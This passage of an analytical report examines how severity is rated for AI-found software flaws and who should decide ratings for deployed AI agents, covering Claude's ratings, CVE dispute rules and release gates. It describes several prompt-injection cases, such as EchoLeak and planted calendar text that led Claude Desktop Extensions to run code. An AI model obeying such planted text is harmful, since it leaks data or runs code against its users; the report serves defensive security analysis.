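The April figure counts exact matches, while the May figure counts findings on the same side of a threshold. This difference can't explain why agreement was lower in May, because the May standard is easier to meet. If Claude rates a flaw critical and a firm rates it high, they don't match exactly, but both put it above the threshold. Exact agreement on findings that Claude rated high or critical therefore can't exceed the share that reviewers confirmed at those levels, which in May was 69% of the valid findings, far below April's 89%.

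The samples must therefore have differed. Anthropic was sending its most severe findings for review in April, so the 198 reports probably weren't full of easy low ratings. But they were an early batch, and the team was concentrating on memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically. Such flaws may be easier to rate than a gap in a program's access rules. A sample of 198 leaves only enough uncertainty to put the true figure between about 84% and 93%.

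The November figure has a more serious selection problem. Claude rated 1,430 of the findings in the table high or critical. The firms kept 1,373 (96%) of these at those levels and lowered only 57 to medium or low. But reviewers had already lowered 493 findings in this way by May, so more than 400 of those seem to be missing from the table.

The missing findings are probably absent because the table covers only findings in the ledger. Anthropic reports the most severe flaws first, so a finding that a firm rated medium may take a long time to reach the ledger. Some of the missing findings may also have been duplicates. The 88.0% therefore partly reflects which findings reached the ledger, and agreement across everything the firms reviewed could be much lower.

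Selection distorts the May figure in the opposite direction. Claude had rated all 1,752 findings high or critical, so the review could reveal ratings that were too high but not flaws that Claude had wrongly rated medium or low. Suppose, for example, that Claude rates 1,000 real flaws, of which 300 deserve a high rating. It wrongly rates 60 of those 300 medium and 60 lesser flaws high. Claude has then rated 300 flaws high and has no overall tendency to overrate, but someone who checks only the flaws it rated high will find that a fifth are overrated and none are underrated.

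In the September set, at most 51.3% of findings could have had a high or critical rating from both Claude and the maintainer. Maintainers must therefore have lowered between 44% and 53% of Claude's high and critical ratings to medium or below, depending on how often they raised its lower ratings. In May, reviewers at the firms lowered 31% of such ratings on valid findings. The gap between 31% and 44% is only weak evidence that maintainers are stricter than firms, because the two sets of findings differ.

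### Whether the firms saw Claude's rating first

Claude and the firms agree far more often than the people in Wunder and colleagues' survey did, but the firms had a full report and could reproduce the flaw.

The firms may also have anchored on Claude's rating. Anthropic records that rating on the report before review, and in May it described the firms as reproducing each issue and then "re-assess[ing]" its severity. That wording suggests the reviewers knew the first rating, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did in any of its descriptions of the process. If they did, some of the 88% could come from reviewers leaving a plausible rating unchanged. Elastic hides the first score from its second reviewer for this reason.

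Anchoring would also make Claude's errors look smaller than they are. A reviewer who sees "critical" and doubts it may settle on "high", even if they would have chosen "medium" without a label. The 132 critical ratings that the firms lowered are better evidence than the 170 they kept, because the reviewers had to depart from any label they had seen.

Claude's ratings can also vary between runs. The security company Tenable tested Mythos Preview for more than 500 hours, and its *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs. Tenable sells conventional scanners and was comparing the model with them, and its figure doesn't separate variation in severity from variation in the number of findings. Even so, a single rating from Claude, like one from a person, is only one of the ratings it might have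 given.

### The missing scoring answers

In June, VulnCheck criticised the ledger for giving severity levels without the CVSS answers behind them. Garrity pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that readers therefore can't tell what is inflating Claude's ratings, or whether the three raters used the same method. A few titles on the dashboard include a CVSS score, such as 9.1 for a flaw in the publishing software Ghost, but don't show how the rater reached it.

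The criticism is fair, and Anthropic's definition of severity makes it more important. A rater who considers only impact would give the same level to a flaw that any stranger can exploit and one that requires an administrator's password, while CVSS gives the second a lower score. If Claude rated impact while maintainers used CVSS, they could agree on every fact about a flaw and still choose different levels. The scoring answers would show whether this had happened.

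Garrity suspects that Claude rated severity using a generic prompt and would do better with one written by a specialist in severity. This is a guess, since Anthropic hasn't published the instructions Claude followed.

Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are weaker. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in the November ledger and asks how Anthropic can still claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. But Anthropic counts a duplicate as real because the flaw exists even if someone has already reported it. VulnCheck also treats the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but in the ledger "duplicate" means that Claude reported the same flaw twice. Anthropic withdraws findings that repeat a known issue.

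The 94.2% includes real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker can normally reach the faulty code. A firm can count such a finding as valid even if the maintainer does not consider it a security problem, so the figure is a limited guide to severity.

### Does Claude overrate flaws, or do maintainers underrate them?

The best evidence that Claude overrates flaws is at the boundary between high and critical. The firms lowered 110 findings from critical to high and raised only 14 from high to critical. Errors equally likely in both directions would have produced more balanced numbers. Selection probably doesn't explain the difference, because Anthropic gives priority to both levels, so high and critical findings had a similar chance of reaching the ledger.

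Individual cases suggest why this happens. Claude gave a critical rating to a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs long sequences of tasks for other software, because an attacker could control tasks belonging to other users. Temporal's maintainers gave it a low score of 2.3. An attacker must already have a privileged internal credential and can affect only tasks they know about. Claude also rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO critical. An outside firm rated it high, and MinIO's maintainers rated it medium because an attacker needs the system's master token and can only read data. Help Net Security notes that such conditions are hard to see in source code.

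Anthropic similarly believes that the firms tend to rate findings lower than Claude does because they take into account the rules that maintainers often have for rating flaws, which Claude can't see. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a good rater working from source code should notice that an attack needs a master token, even without knowing the project's rules.

Claude doesn't always overrate severity. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports in November from Anthropic's new scanner. He writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the scanner rated one medium and 44 low. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the status of 34 of them. Stenberg found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low, and the other nine were still awaiting a decision.

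The scanner gave its curl findings modest severity ratings, but most of the findings Stenberg had decided on deserved no rating. Comparing only the confirmed flaws would leave out the 19 rejections and show Claude and Stenberg in close agreement.

A different test of the scanner gave much better results. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers examined 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical, and judged one invalid. Another 11 were duplicates. The results don't show how many of the 97 deserved their high or critical rating. Anthropic acknowledges that the scanner can overstate severity, and maintainers who sign up can now specify how flaws in their project should be rated.

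Maintainers, like vendors, have a reason to choose a lower rating, because they have to make the repairs. Several have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they can't keep up. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, a lower rating can also give them more time before publication. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will aim to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45, and it will generally defer to the maintainer on severity. This rule can't have caused the September gap, because the earlier policy gave every flaw the same 90 days.

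Firms kept 96% of Claude's high and critical ratings in the ledger in November, while maintainers had kept only about half in September. The ledger grew a lot in between and not every entry had a firm's rating, but a gap that large suggests that maintainers rate lower than firms on similar findings. It doesn't show which is right. The MinIO maintainers had a good reason for their medium rating, and maintainers generally know best how people use their software.

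Records of real attacks can't settle the question either. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws with CVE numbers that it could credit to Anthropic. One of the two is the critical flaw in Ghost. The low number suggests that most of the flaws pose a modest near-term risk, but it doesn't show that their severity is low.

On balance, Claude seems to overrate flaws, particularly by calling high ones critical. It is unclear whether maintainers also underrate them. The clearest test would be to compare the three parties' reasons, as well as their ratings, on findings that all of them had rated. Anyone can check a reason such as a maintainer's claim that the attacker needs a credential.

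Newer models may rate severity better. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview judges severity better than earlier models did. Anthropic's dashboard combines the ratings of several Claude models, so its totals can't show how much each new model improves.

### Scoring from a written description

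Two other projects try to make automatic ratings more reliable. In *Agentic VM*, Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe AgenticVM, a system that processes the output of ordinary software scanners and fills in missing CVSS scores. They report 89.3% accuracy, which measures something different from Anthropic's 88% and 89%, although the numbers are similar.

AgenticVM predicts severity scores with BERT-small, a small language model that sorts text into categories. Arifin and colleagues trained it on descriptions of known flaws from public databases and the recorded values of the eight CVSS version 3.1 base metrics for each flaw. They then tested it on 16,989 flaws held out of training. Averaged across the eight metrics, the model predicted the recorded value 89.3% of the time. It did worst on the privileges an attacker needs (83%) and best on attack complexity (94%).

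Even with high average accuracy per metric, the model gets at least one metric wrong for many flaws. If errors on the eight metrics were unrelated, it would get all eight right for about 40% of flaws. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to fall on the same difficult flaws, but it can't exceed the model's 83% accuracy on the privileges metric.

No one re-rated the flaws for this test, so the 89.3% measures how well the model reproduces the databases' answers, including any mistakes in them. The model also had an easier task than Claude. It read a finished description, which often mentions that an attacker needs no account or must persuade someone to open a file, while Claude had to work out such facts from the code.

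The prediction model played only a small part in the trials of the full system, because all but two of the 341 distinct flaws that AgenticVM processed across four scenarios already had official scores. Those two were in an artificial report that Arifin and colleagues wrote to test the prediction step. The system flags low-confidence predictions for a person to review, which seems sensible for any automatic rating.

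### Lowering ratings that the evidence doesn't support

*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (Dos Santos, 2026) addresses overrating more directly. It concerns NeuroSploit, an AI tool that attacks websites to find flaws. Such tools often rate a flaw by its type, so they rate every SQL injection (an attack that slips commands into a database query) as critical, even when they extracted no data.

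Dos Santos added a second model, Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text. After NeuroSploit reports a finding, Jev estimates the probability that the recorded evidence demonstrates real harm. If the probability is too low, the tool recalculates the impact part of the CVSS score to count only the harm that the evidence supports. In a later version, Jev also estimates how sensitive the exposed data is, on a scale from none to secrets such as passwords.

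Dos Santos ran NeuroSploit once with Jev and once without it, on a practice website with 13 planted flaws. The run without Jev reported five critical findings, and the run with Jev reported two, after lowering or otherwise adjusting nine ratings. The run without Jev found 10 of the planted flaws, and the run with Jev found 9.

These results don't show that the lower ratings were more accurate. The researcher knew which flaws the site contained, but nobody independent had rated their severity. An AI tool may also behave differently between runs, so a single run of each version can't separate Jev's effect from chance, as dos Santos acknowledges.

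One of the lowered ratings was clearly wrong. The site had a flaw that let any customer read the administrator's password and a working access key. The tool scored the flaw 9.1 (critical) without Jev and 3.1 (low) with Jev. The score fell because the tool had described the stolen password in its written account but left the evidence field empty. Dos Santos changed the tool to copy such evidence into the right field, and the score returned to 9.1. A rule that lowers unsupported ratings can therefore make a severe flaw look minor when the records are incomplete.

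The method also wouldn't fix every kind of overrating in Anthropic's programme. Jev's adjustment changes only the impact part of the score, so it would do little to correct the rating of the Temporal flaw, where Claude's main mistake was about the access an attacker needs beforehand.

Flaws in agents would make both problems harder. An AI rater may not see the permissions that severity depends on, and evidence from a test can understate the harm. Suppose the invented email assistant forwards a dummy document because the testers kept real payroll files out of the test. A rule that counts only demonstrated harm would give the flaw a low rating, although the same attack on the live assistant could expose everyone's salary. NeuroSploit's reports give demonstrated and potential impact separately. A team testing agents would need both figures, and would need someone who knows the live system to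 check the potential impact.

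## Who decides when finder and vendor disagree

When a finder and a vendor rate the same flaw differently, as Claude and open-source maintainers often do, nobody has general authority to decide between them. The vendor's rating usually prevails, because the vendor controls the fix, decides whether to pay a bounty and often writes the flaw's entry in the public catalogue. A finder who disagrees can publish a different rating and can sometimes appeal to the people who run the catalogue.

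Most of the rules for such disputes come from ordinary software, but they also cover agents that a company sells or publishes. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CVE catalogue should not list flaws in products that were never publicly available. A company that builds an email assistant only for its own staff therefore can't expect an outsider to settle a dispute about it.

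### What each party knows and stands to gain

| Party | What it knows best | Benefit of a high rating | Benefit of a low rating | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | How the attack works and what it achieved in tests | A larger bounty, publicity, perhaps new customers | Almost none | The accuracy of the report |
| Vendor or maintainer | The code, the intended design and similar past reports | Customers install the fix sooner | Less urgent repairs, less bad publicity | Repairing the product |
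| Independent firm | What the report and its own tests show | Depends on who pays it | Depends on who pays it | The quality of its work, to its client |
| Public scoring body | Public information about many products | None | None | Consistent public records |

A finder who exaggerates may lose credibility. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an independent commentary from Office 365 for IT Pros, is wary of overhyped reports from researchers. Firms that check findings may also be less independent than they sound. The six that check Claude's findings work for Anthropic, so they are independent of the maintainer but not of the finder.

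None of these parties knows how a particular customer has set up its agent. The deploying organisation has that information and decides for itself whether to run the agent.

### When an AI company is the finder

Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer on severity but makes exceptions, such as when it has credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. In that case, it aims to publish after seven days and may allow seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix. The maintainer's rating stands but doesn't affect the deadline, which makes sense because active attacks raise the risk even if the harm from each one is modest.

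Anthropic gives up little by deferring to a maintainer's severity rating, because under its 2027 rules a medium rating delays publication by only 15 days compared with a high one. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days at either level. A maintainer can't settle the disagreement by staying silent, because Anthropic aims to take a finding to an outside coordinator if it gets no reply within 15 days.

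OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits the company to no strict timetable. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but no rule requires it to defer to the vendor, and it may publish if the two sides hold materially different views on severity or patching. Even if a vendor keeps its low rating, it can't rely on that rating to keep the flaw private. This gives OpenAI more leverage than Anthropic has, and maintainers less idea of when a flaw will become public.

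### When an AI company is the vendor

OpenAI and Anthropic each reserve the right to judge flaws that outsiders report in their products. OpenAI's security team determines a flaw's impact and severity (OpenAI, 2025). The company assigns CVE numbers only to exploitable and important security issues, and generally not to flaws on its own servers. Anthropic's bounty terms from May 2026 don't set out severity levels, but Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists.

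Neither company mentions a way to appeal. Both exclude problems with a model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks, but neither names prompt injection. A researcher whose planted text makes an agent leak a file therefore has to persuade the company that the product is at fault and not just the model.

Anthropic lets the code's owner decide, whether Anthropic is the finder or the vendor. OpenAI decides the severity of flaws in its own products but reserves the right to publish over another vendor's objection.

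Anthropic's terms also ask researchers not to tell any third party about a flaw until they have the company's written confirmation. Read literally, this could stop a researcher from taking a rejected report to an outside body. The CVE Program addressed this kind of restriction in August 2026. Organisations that assign CVE numbers must now offer a way to request one without terms that obstruct assignment or publication, or they lose the right to decide first. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became such an organisation on July 28, 2026, so it has to follow that rule.

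### Who controls the public record

The numbering authority that assigns a flaw its CVE number also writes the entry and can give it a severity score. The authority whose scope best fits the flaw, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a number.

A finder can challenge a vendor's refusal to assign a CVE number. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the flaw is still private, the finder has to use the dispute procedure set out by the CVE Program (2022). It starts with the numbering authority responsible for the product, often the vendor itself, and moves up through the Roots. If the dispute is valid, MITRE, which maintains the programme, can assign the number that the vendor refused. People can also dispute the contents of a published entry, which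 would include its score, but none of this affects the bounty.

Some challenges succeed. CVE Board minutes describe a case in which one authority did not consider a report to be a vulnerability, and the authority that disagreed published the entry. The rules also favour listing. If a vendor says a flaw exists, other authorities should agree, but there is no matching rule for a vendor that denies one. An authority that can't reach a clear decision should assign a number.

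Some people in open source want maintainers to have more control. In a November 2025 discussion on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025), Rodrigo Freire urged projects to become their own numbering authorities to keep out bogus entries based on AI-assisted reports. Another participant feared corporate capture and a loss of independence.

Dumbris (2026) reports in *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers* that the Cloud Security Alliance's CSAI Foundation became a more specialised CVE numbering authority in April 2026. The foundation covers AI infrastructure, including MCP servers, which connect agents to tools. A vendor with its own numbering authority would normally still decide first.

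### What the US database now scores

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to provide a second opinion on severity. Until April 2026, NIST's policy was to score every entry itself, even if the numbering authority had already done so. NIST ended this policy because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and its analysts couldn't keep up (NIST, 2026). New entries passed 100,000 in 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

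NIST now concentrates on flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software used by the federal government, and flaws in critical software. Even for these, NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* provides for a score from NIST only in certain cases:

- The entry has no score yet.
- An analyst working on the entry notices that the existing score doesn't fit the CVSS guidelines or the public evidence, and chooses to provide another.
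- A user asks for a score.

Users can also ask NIST to work on flaws outside the three groups. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists operating systems, web browsers and remote access tools among the types of critical software, but does not list AI agents. A flaw in an agent could still qualify if federal agencies use the product.

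Many entries will now have only one score, often the vendor's, and nobody will routinely check it. An earlier check suggests that this matters. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (NIST, 2025) compared NIST's and Microsoft's answers for 40 flaws and found that 263 of 320 matched (82.2%). The other 57 differed, an average of about 1.4 per flaw, and a single difference can change the severity level.

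The finder may also provide the only score. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial, leading AI companies can assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other people's software. The maintainer can choose a different authority, but if none has acted after 72 hours, the AI company can publish the entry itself. It can't do this for vendors that are numbering authorities. The pilot requires people to validate each finding, but requires validation of severity only "where practical". A rating that started with an AI model could therefore become the only public one for a flaw in a small open-source project.

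### EchoLeak, a flaw with two official scores

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider obtain a company's internal data. Researchers at the security company Aim Security studied the assistant for about three months, and one of them told Fortune (2025) that the attack was the AI agent equivalent of a "zero click" attack on a phone, which needs no action from the victim. Microsoft accepted that the flaw was serious, but its severity rating differed from that of the National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

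The entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the NVD. They agreed on six of the eight metrics. On integrity, Microsoft recorded a low loss and the NVD recorded none. On scope, only Microsoft judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component. Adopting only Microsoft's integrity rating would raise the NVD's score to 8.2, and adopting only its scope rating would raise it to 8.6, so the flaw is critical only if both are adopted.

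The entry gives no reason for either score. The NVD's integrity rating fits the public description, which mentions only information disclosure. NIST's analysts work only from public material, while Microsoft may have known about other effects. The disagreement over scope is unsurprising, since raters in Wunder and colleagues' survey also disagreed on that metric. CISA separately recorded the technical impact as "total", the higher of its two levels, which fits Microsoft's score better than the NVD's.

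The vendor gave the higher score in this case, even though vendors usually benefit from lower ones. Microsoft had less to lose than usual because Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers and the company's scoring record already listed an official fix. A critical rating could still bring bad publicity, but customers had no patch to install.

### Reports that vendors turned down

In February 2026, the security company LayerX disclosed a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that let Anthropic's assistant use other programs. An attacker could plant text that led the assistant to run harmful code on the user's computer. In *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, LayerX gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10, arguing that the extensions run with full system privileges and that the assistant can pass information from a low-risk source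 to a high-risk tool without the user's consent.

Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, saying that it "falls outside our current threat model". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic described the feature as designed for local development. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't dispute the facts. The debate was about whether AI vendors should ship secure products or customers' security chiefs should adjust the settings.

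LayerX's score of 10 looks slightly too high. The attack requires some user interaction, since it starts with a user asking Claude to check a calendar and deal with what it finds. Under CVSS 3.1, this would lower the score to 9.6, which is still critical. Anthropic had little to gain by disputing the score, and a vendor that places a report outside its threat model doesn't have to discuss it.

The security company Tenable had a similar disagreement over GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* rated the flaw medium. The vendor replied that it wasn't a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a project's files, should deal with it. That defence relies on users to spot a dangerous project, which is difficult if one instruction is planted among thousands of harmless files. It also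 took Tenable four weeks from first contact to get the report to Microsoft, GitHub's owner. GitHub had told Tenable to use HackerOne, which Tenable said it couldn't do.

In January 2026, Microsoft also rejected four reports about Copilot from the engineer John Russell, saying they did not qualify as vulnerabilities, according to TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection*. In all these disputes, the two sides disagreed about whether there was anything to rate. The vendor never reached the point of rating severity, so a better severity scale wouldn't have helped.

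### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

Vendors have a reasonable argument for rejecting such reports. Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro points out in The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* that current language models can't distinguish content from instructions. If every model will follow some planted text, another example reveals little, and no patch will end the problem. Microsoft blocked an attack on an agent built with its Copilot Studio in April 2025, after the security company Zenity reported it. But Office 365 for IT Pros quotes Zenity's warning that filters aren't enough, because attackers can express the same instruction in many ways.

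The CVE rules partly support these vendors. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" defence doesn't normally count as a vulnerability, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. So a new wording that gets past an email filter usually wouldn't qualify.

However, the rules don't let vendors dismiss prompt injection altogether. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes conditions that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Numbering authorities can't refuse to assign a CVE number solely because the product uses AI. EchoLeak received a CVE number and two severity scores under the description "AI command injection".

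Both positions make sense if the model is considered separately from the product built around it. A model's tendency to follow planted text is a known limit of the technology, but whether that text can make an agent send a file or run a program without approval is a design choice that can be changed.

A CVE rule for products that depend on other products offers a way to apply this distinction. If the underlying product can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number. Otherwise, one number covers them all. An email assistant can ask a person before it sends anything, so one that sends confidential documents to strangers without asking has a flaw of its own. Approval is arguably not a secure solution, because a busy employee may approve anything. But if the authority is unsure whether a secure way exists, the rule still favours separate numbers.

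Responsibility depends largely on who chose the dangerous setting. The CVE Program generally treats a default as a vulnerability if it directly enables an attack or causes surprising security behaviour, though it may exempt a default that is well documented and widely known. It generally doesn't treat a well-documented change by an authorised user as a vulnerability. Anthropic's bounty terms make a similar distinction for Claude Code, its programming agent. They treat ways to bypass the permission prompt as vulnerabilities, but hold users responsible for certain dangers once those users have turned on automatic acceptance of edits.

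By the same standard, the vendor of the hypothetical email assistant would be responsible if the assistant shipped with permission to email anyone unprompted. If the company had switched off an approval step despite a clear warning, the company would be responsible for managing the risk.

The dispute over Claude Desktop Extensions is harder to judge. Users choose which extensions to install, which supports Anthropic's position. But someone who installs one extension for a calendar and another for running commands may not expect text from the first to control the second. On balance, LayerX has the better case for rating this as a flaw, although that doesn't make its score of 10 correct.

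### The case for deferring to the vendor

*The NVD Course Correction*, an article in the cybersecurity publication SecureWorld, includes an argument for trusting the party closest to the code and then checking its rating against one's own circumstances. The vendor often knows something that the finder has missed. For instance, Temporal's and MinIO's maintainers knew that attackers would need privileged credentials, which justified lower ratings than Claude's.

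This argument is strongest when the vendor gives a reason that others can check. For example, anyone with the software can test whether an attack needs a credential. But a vendor that calls an attack "outside our threat model" is only stating what it has decided to defend against. Customers may accept that decision, but they learn nothing from it about the harm the attack could do.

Deference also needs a limit for cases where the vendor is wrong. Anthropic's exception for active exploitation provides one, but it may apply only after attackers have done some damage. Evidence of exploitation could also be hard to find when the target is an agent, because a hijacked agent uses permissions it legitimately holds and its actions may look normal in the logs.

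### The case for an independent rater

An independent rater has no repairs to pay for and no bounty to gain, and can apply the same rules to every vendor. An independent rating is most useful when a vendor denies that a vulnerability exists, since the vendor's own rating can't help then. It also helps correct errors that a reader can spot in the scoring answers, such as a "zero-click" label on an attack that begins with a user's request.

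Independent raters can still lack information, though. The NVD had no commercial interest in EchoLeak, but its lower score may simply reflect how little detail the public description gave. A private firm could get access to the product, but someone would have to pay it, and its raters might still disagree with one another. Replacing the vendor's rating with an outsider's would therefore remove the influence of the vendor's commercial interest but might introduce other errors.

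A more modest arrangement would start with the vendor's rating, require the vendor to publish how it answered each scoring question and why, and let an outsider review disputed ratings. People can already dispute CVE entries and ask NIST for a second score. But NIST gets to flaws outside its priority groups only as resources allow, so a company running the affected agent may have to act before anyone has settled the rating.

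## What the approving security team decides

A company that wants to run an agent has to decide what to do about a flaw even if the finder and the vendor are still arguing over its rating. This involves three decisions, which people often treat as one:

- **The technical rating** is how much harm the flaw could do in general.
- **The adjustment** is how much harm it could do in this deployment, given the agent's permissions, data and defences.
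- **Risk acceptance** is whether the organisation will run the agent despite the flaw.

The approving security team should adjust the severity rating. It should normally take the technical rating from a triager and leave risk acceptance to a senior manager. Official guidance and practical argument provide most of the support for this division of work. One large study shows how much the adjustment can matter, but it covers cloud settings, not agents.

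### Who should make each decision

The triager is the best person to give the technical rating, because they have the test record and know the scale. This rating should be the same for every organisation that runs the product, so no organisation's launch date should affect it. For the invented email assistant, the technical rating is 8.2 (high) on CVSS, assuming the assistant can open sensitive files.

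The customer adjusts the severity score for its own environment, because the adjustment depends on facts that the finder and vendor rarely have. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) labels a base score alone CVSS-B and a base score adjusted for one environment CVSS-BE. A company that uses a vendor's CVSS-B score unchanged in its release decision has skipped the adjustment.

OWASP expects developers to tell the security team how the agent works, operations staff to describe the existing controls and logs, and the system's owner to say how much the business depends on it. An AI security lead then checks the answers that go into the score. If the email assistant can open only sales brochures, the team changes the confidentiality answer from high to low, and the score falls to 6.3 (medium).

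The team should change an answer only because of a fact about the deployment. An expensive repair or an important launch may be a good reason to accept a flaw, but neither makes the flaw less harmful. Suppose a company has a sound reason to run an agent with a high-severity flaw for a two-week trial. The team should record the flaw as "high, accepted for two weeks", so that the next team to read the record knows both how severe the flaw is and how long it was accepted for. If the team records it as medium to get the trial approved, the next team will underestimate the harm the flaw could do.

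The person who accepts the risk should be senior enough to weigh the harm against the benefits and to stop the agent if things go wrong. Security staff can describe the consequences of a leaked payroll file, but they don't run the payroll department and can't say how a month's delay would affect it. Microsoft divides the work similarly when it releases its own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which Microsoft staff recommend a release and executive officers make the final decision. Staff must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh it.

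Even if one person makes all three decisions, recording them separately lets a later reader see whether that person thought the flaw was minor or thought it was serious but accepted it.

### The authorizing official in US government

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) defines an *authorizing official* as someone at a US federal agency with the authority to take formal responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. An agency can't put a system into service without that person's approval. The framework covers federal computer systems of all kinds and is older than today's AI agents.

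NIST (2021) describes the process in a set of answers to common questions:

1. The system's owner assembles the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports and a plan for fixing known weaknesses.
2. The authorizing official reviews them, consults other senior officials, and weighs the risk against the agency's needs and its tolerance for risk.
3. The official approves or refuses. An approval comes with terms and conditions, and either an end date or a schedule of reviews.
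4. The agency monitors whether the system still meets the terms, and the official can withdraw the approval if it doesn't.

The authorizing official can delegate the preparation but not the decision. The system's owner can't hold this role, because the same person would then be requesting and granting approval. The official can't give interim approval but can give a short authorization for testing in the live environment. If the official refuses to renew approval for a system already in use, all activity on it stops.

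This process does not require the official to change a severity rating. An official who decides that an agency needs a system despite a serious weakness can accept the risk, and the weakness stays in the assessment reports. Even when assessors retest a repaired weakness, they add the new results and leave the original ones unchanged.

A private company could use most of these rules for agents, but would probably have trouble with the monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and loosely structured, and that an agent may start secondary tasks its operators can't see. An official who relies on monitoring to justify a long approval should first check that someone can interpret the logs.

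### Release gates for agents

A release gate is a point in development that an agent can't pass until someone approves it. In version 0.8 of AIVSS, OWASP recommends release gates and divides responsibility for them between two groups.

The senior group is an AI Governance Board. It includes the heads of security, legal affairs, risk and privacy, a leader who can judge the effects on people and the organisation, and a manager who is responsible for the business rules. The board decides which kinds of agent the organisation allows, whether they may run in development, testing or live use, and what controls each level of risk requires.

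A separate AI Risk Classification Committee of security, privacy, compliance and engineering specialists classifies each agent as high, moderate or low risk before deployment and again during major changes. It uses AIVSS scores and its members' judgement. The classification determines how much testing the agent needs, whether a person must approve its actions, and whether it has to go to the board or a small release committee. Low-risk agents can take a faster route.

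This arrangement concentrates scrutiny on the agents that could do the most damage, but it leaves important questions open. The committee classifies agents, while a red team reports individual findings. OWASP recommends reassessing an agent at regular intervals, after a major design change, and when new attack techniques appear. Companies should also reassess an agent after a serious finding in their own tests, which OWASP doesn't mention. OWASP also doesn't set a score at which approval must be withheld.

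It is also unclear who accepts the risk. OWASP says only that this should happen at the appropriate level of the organisation. On a committee, each member can assume that somebody else has looked closely at the worst finding. Naming one person to accept the risk, as NIST does, would avoid this while keeping the committee.

*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) sets out stricter gates for an AI system that helps security analysts. The first gate allows an offline review once a design, data limits and the material for a threat model exist. A later gate allows controlled live use only after reviewers have the pilot results, evidence that the audit records are complete, and a record that someone has accepted the remaining risk.

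### The case for the team as final judge of severity

The approving team can find out what the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers two useful ideas for this. An agent's "effective blast radius" is the harm it could still do after the organisation has enforced its controls. Its "maximum completed effect" is the worst thing it could do before another independent decision is needed. An assistant that can only draft emails has a much smaller maximum completed effect than one that can send them, even if both run on the same model and have the same flaw.

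The team is also accountable for the release. OpenAI holds that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. This position benefits OpenAI as a vendor, but it is reasonable for choices only the customer can make, such as which files an agent may open.

Another reason to have someone look at the actual deployment is that some general rules of thumb work badly for agents. At a conference in October 2026, Jay Gazlay, a vulnerability management official at CISA, said that most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored. According to MeriTalk, he urged agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and on flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A team that focuses on internet-facing systems could overlook an email assistant running on an internal server, even though the assistant reads whatever strangers send it.

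FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) has a better test for such cases. A flaw counts as internet-reachable if harmful input from the internet could trigger it, even indirectly. The email assistant's flaw easily meets that test.

The team's judgement should be final for this deployment only. It doesn't change the vendor's public score or bind another company. A senior manager in the organisation should be able to accept a flaw that the team has rated high, but not change the rating to medium.

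### A study of cloud findings in their settings

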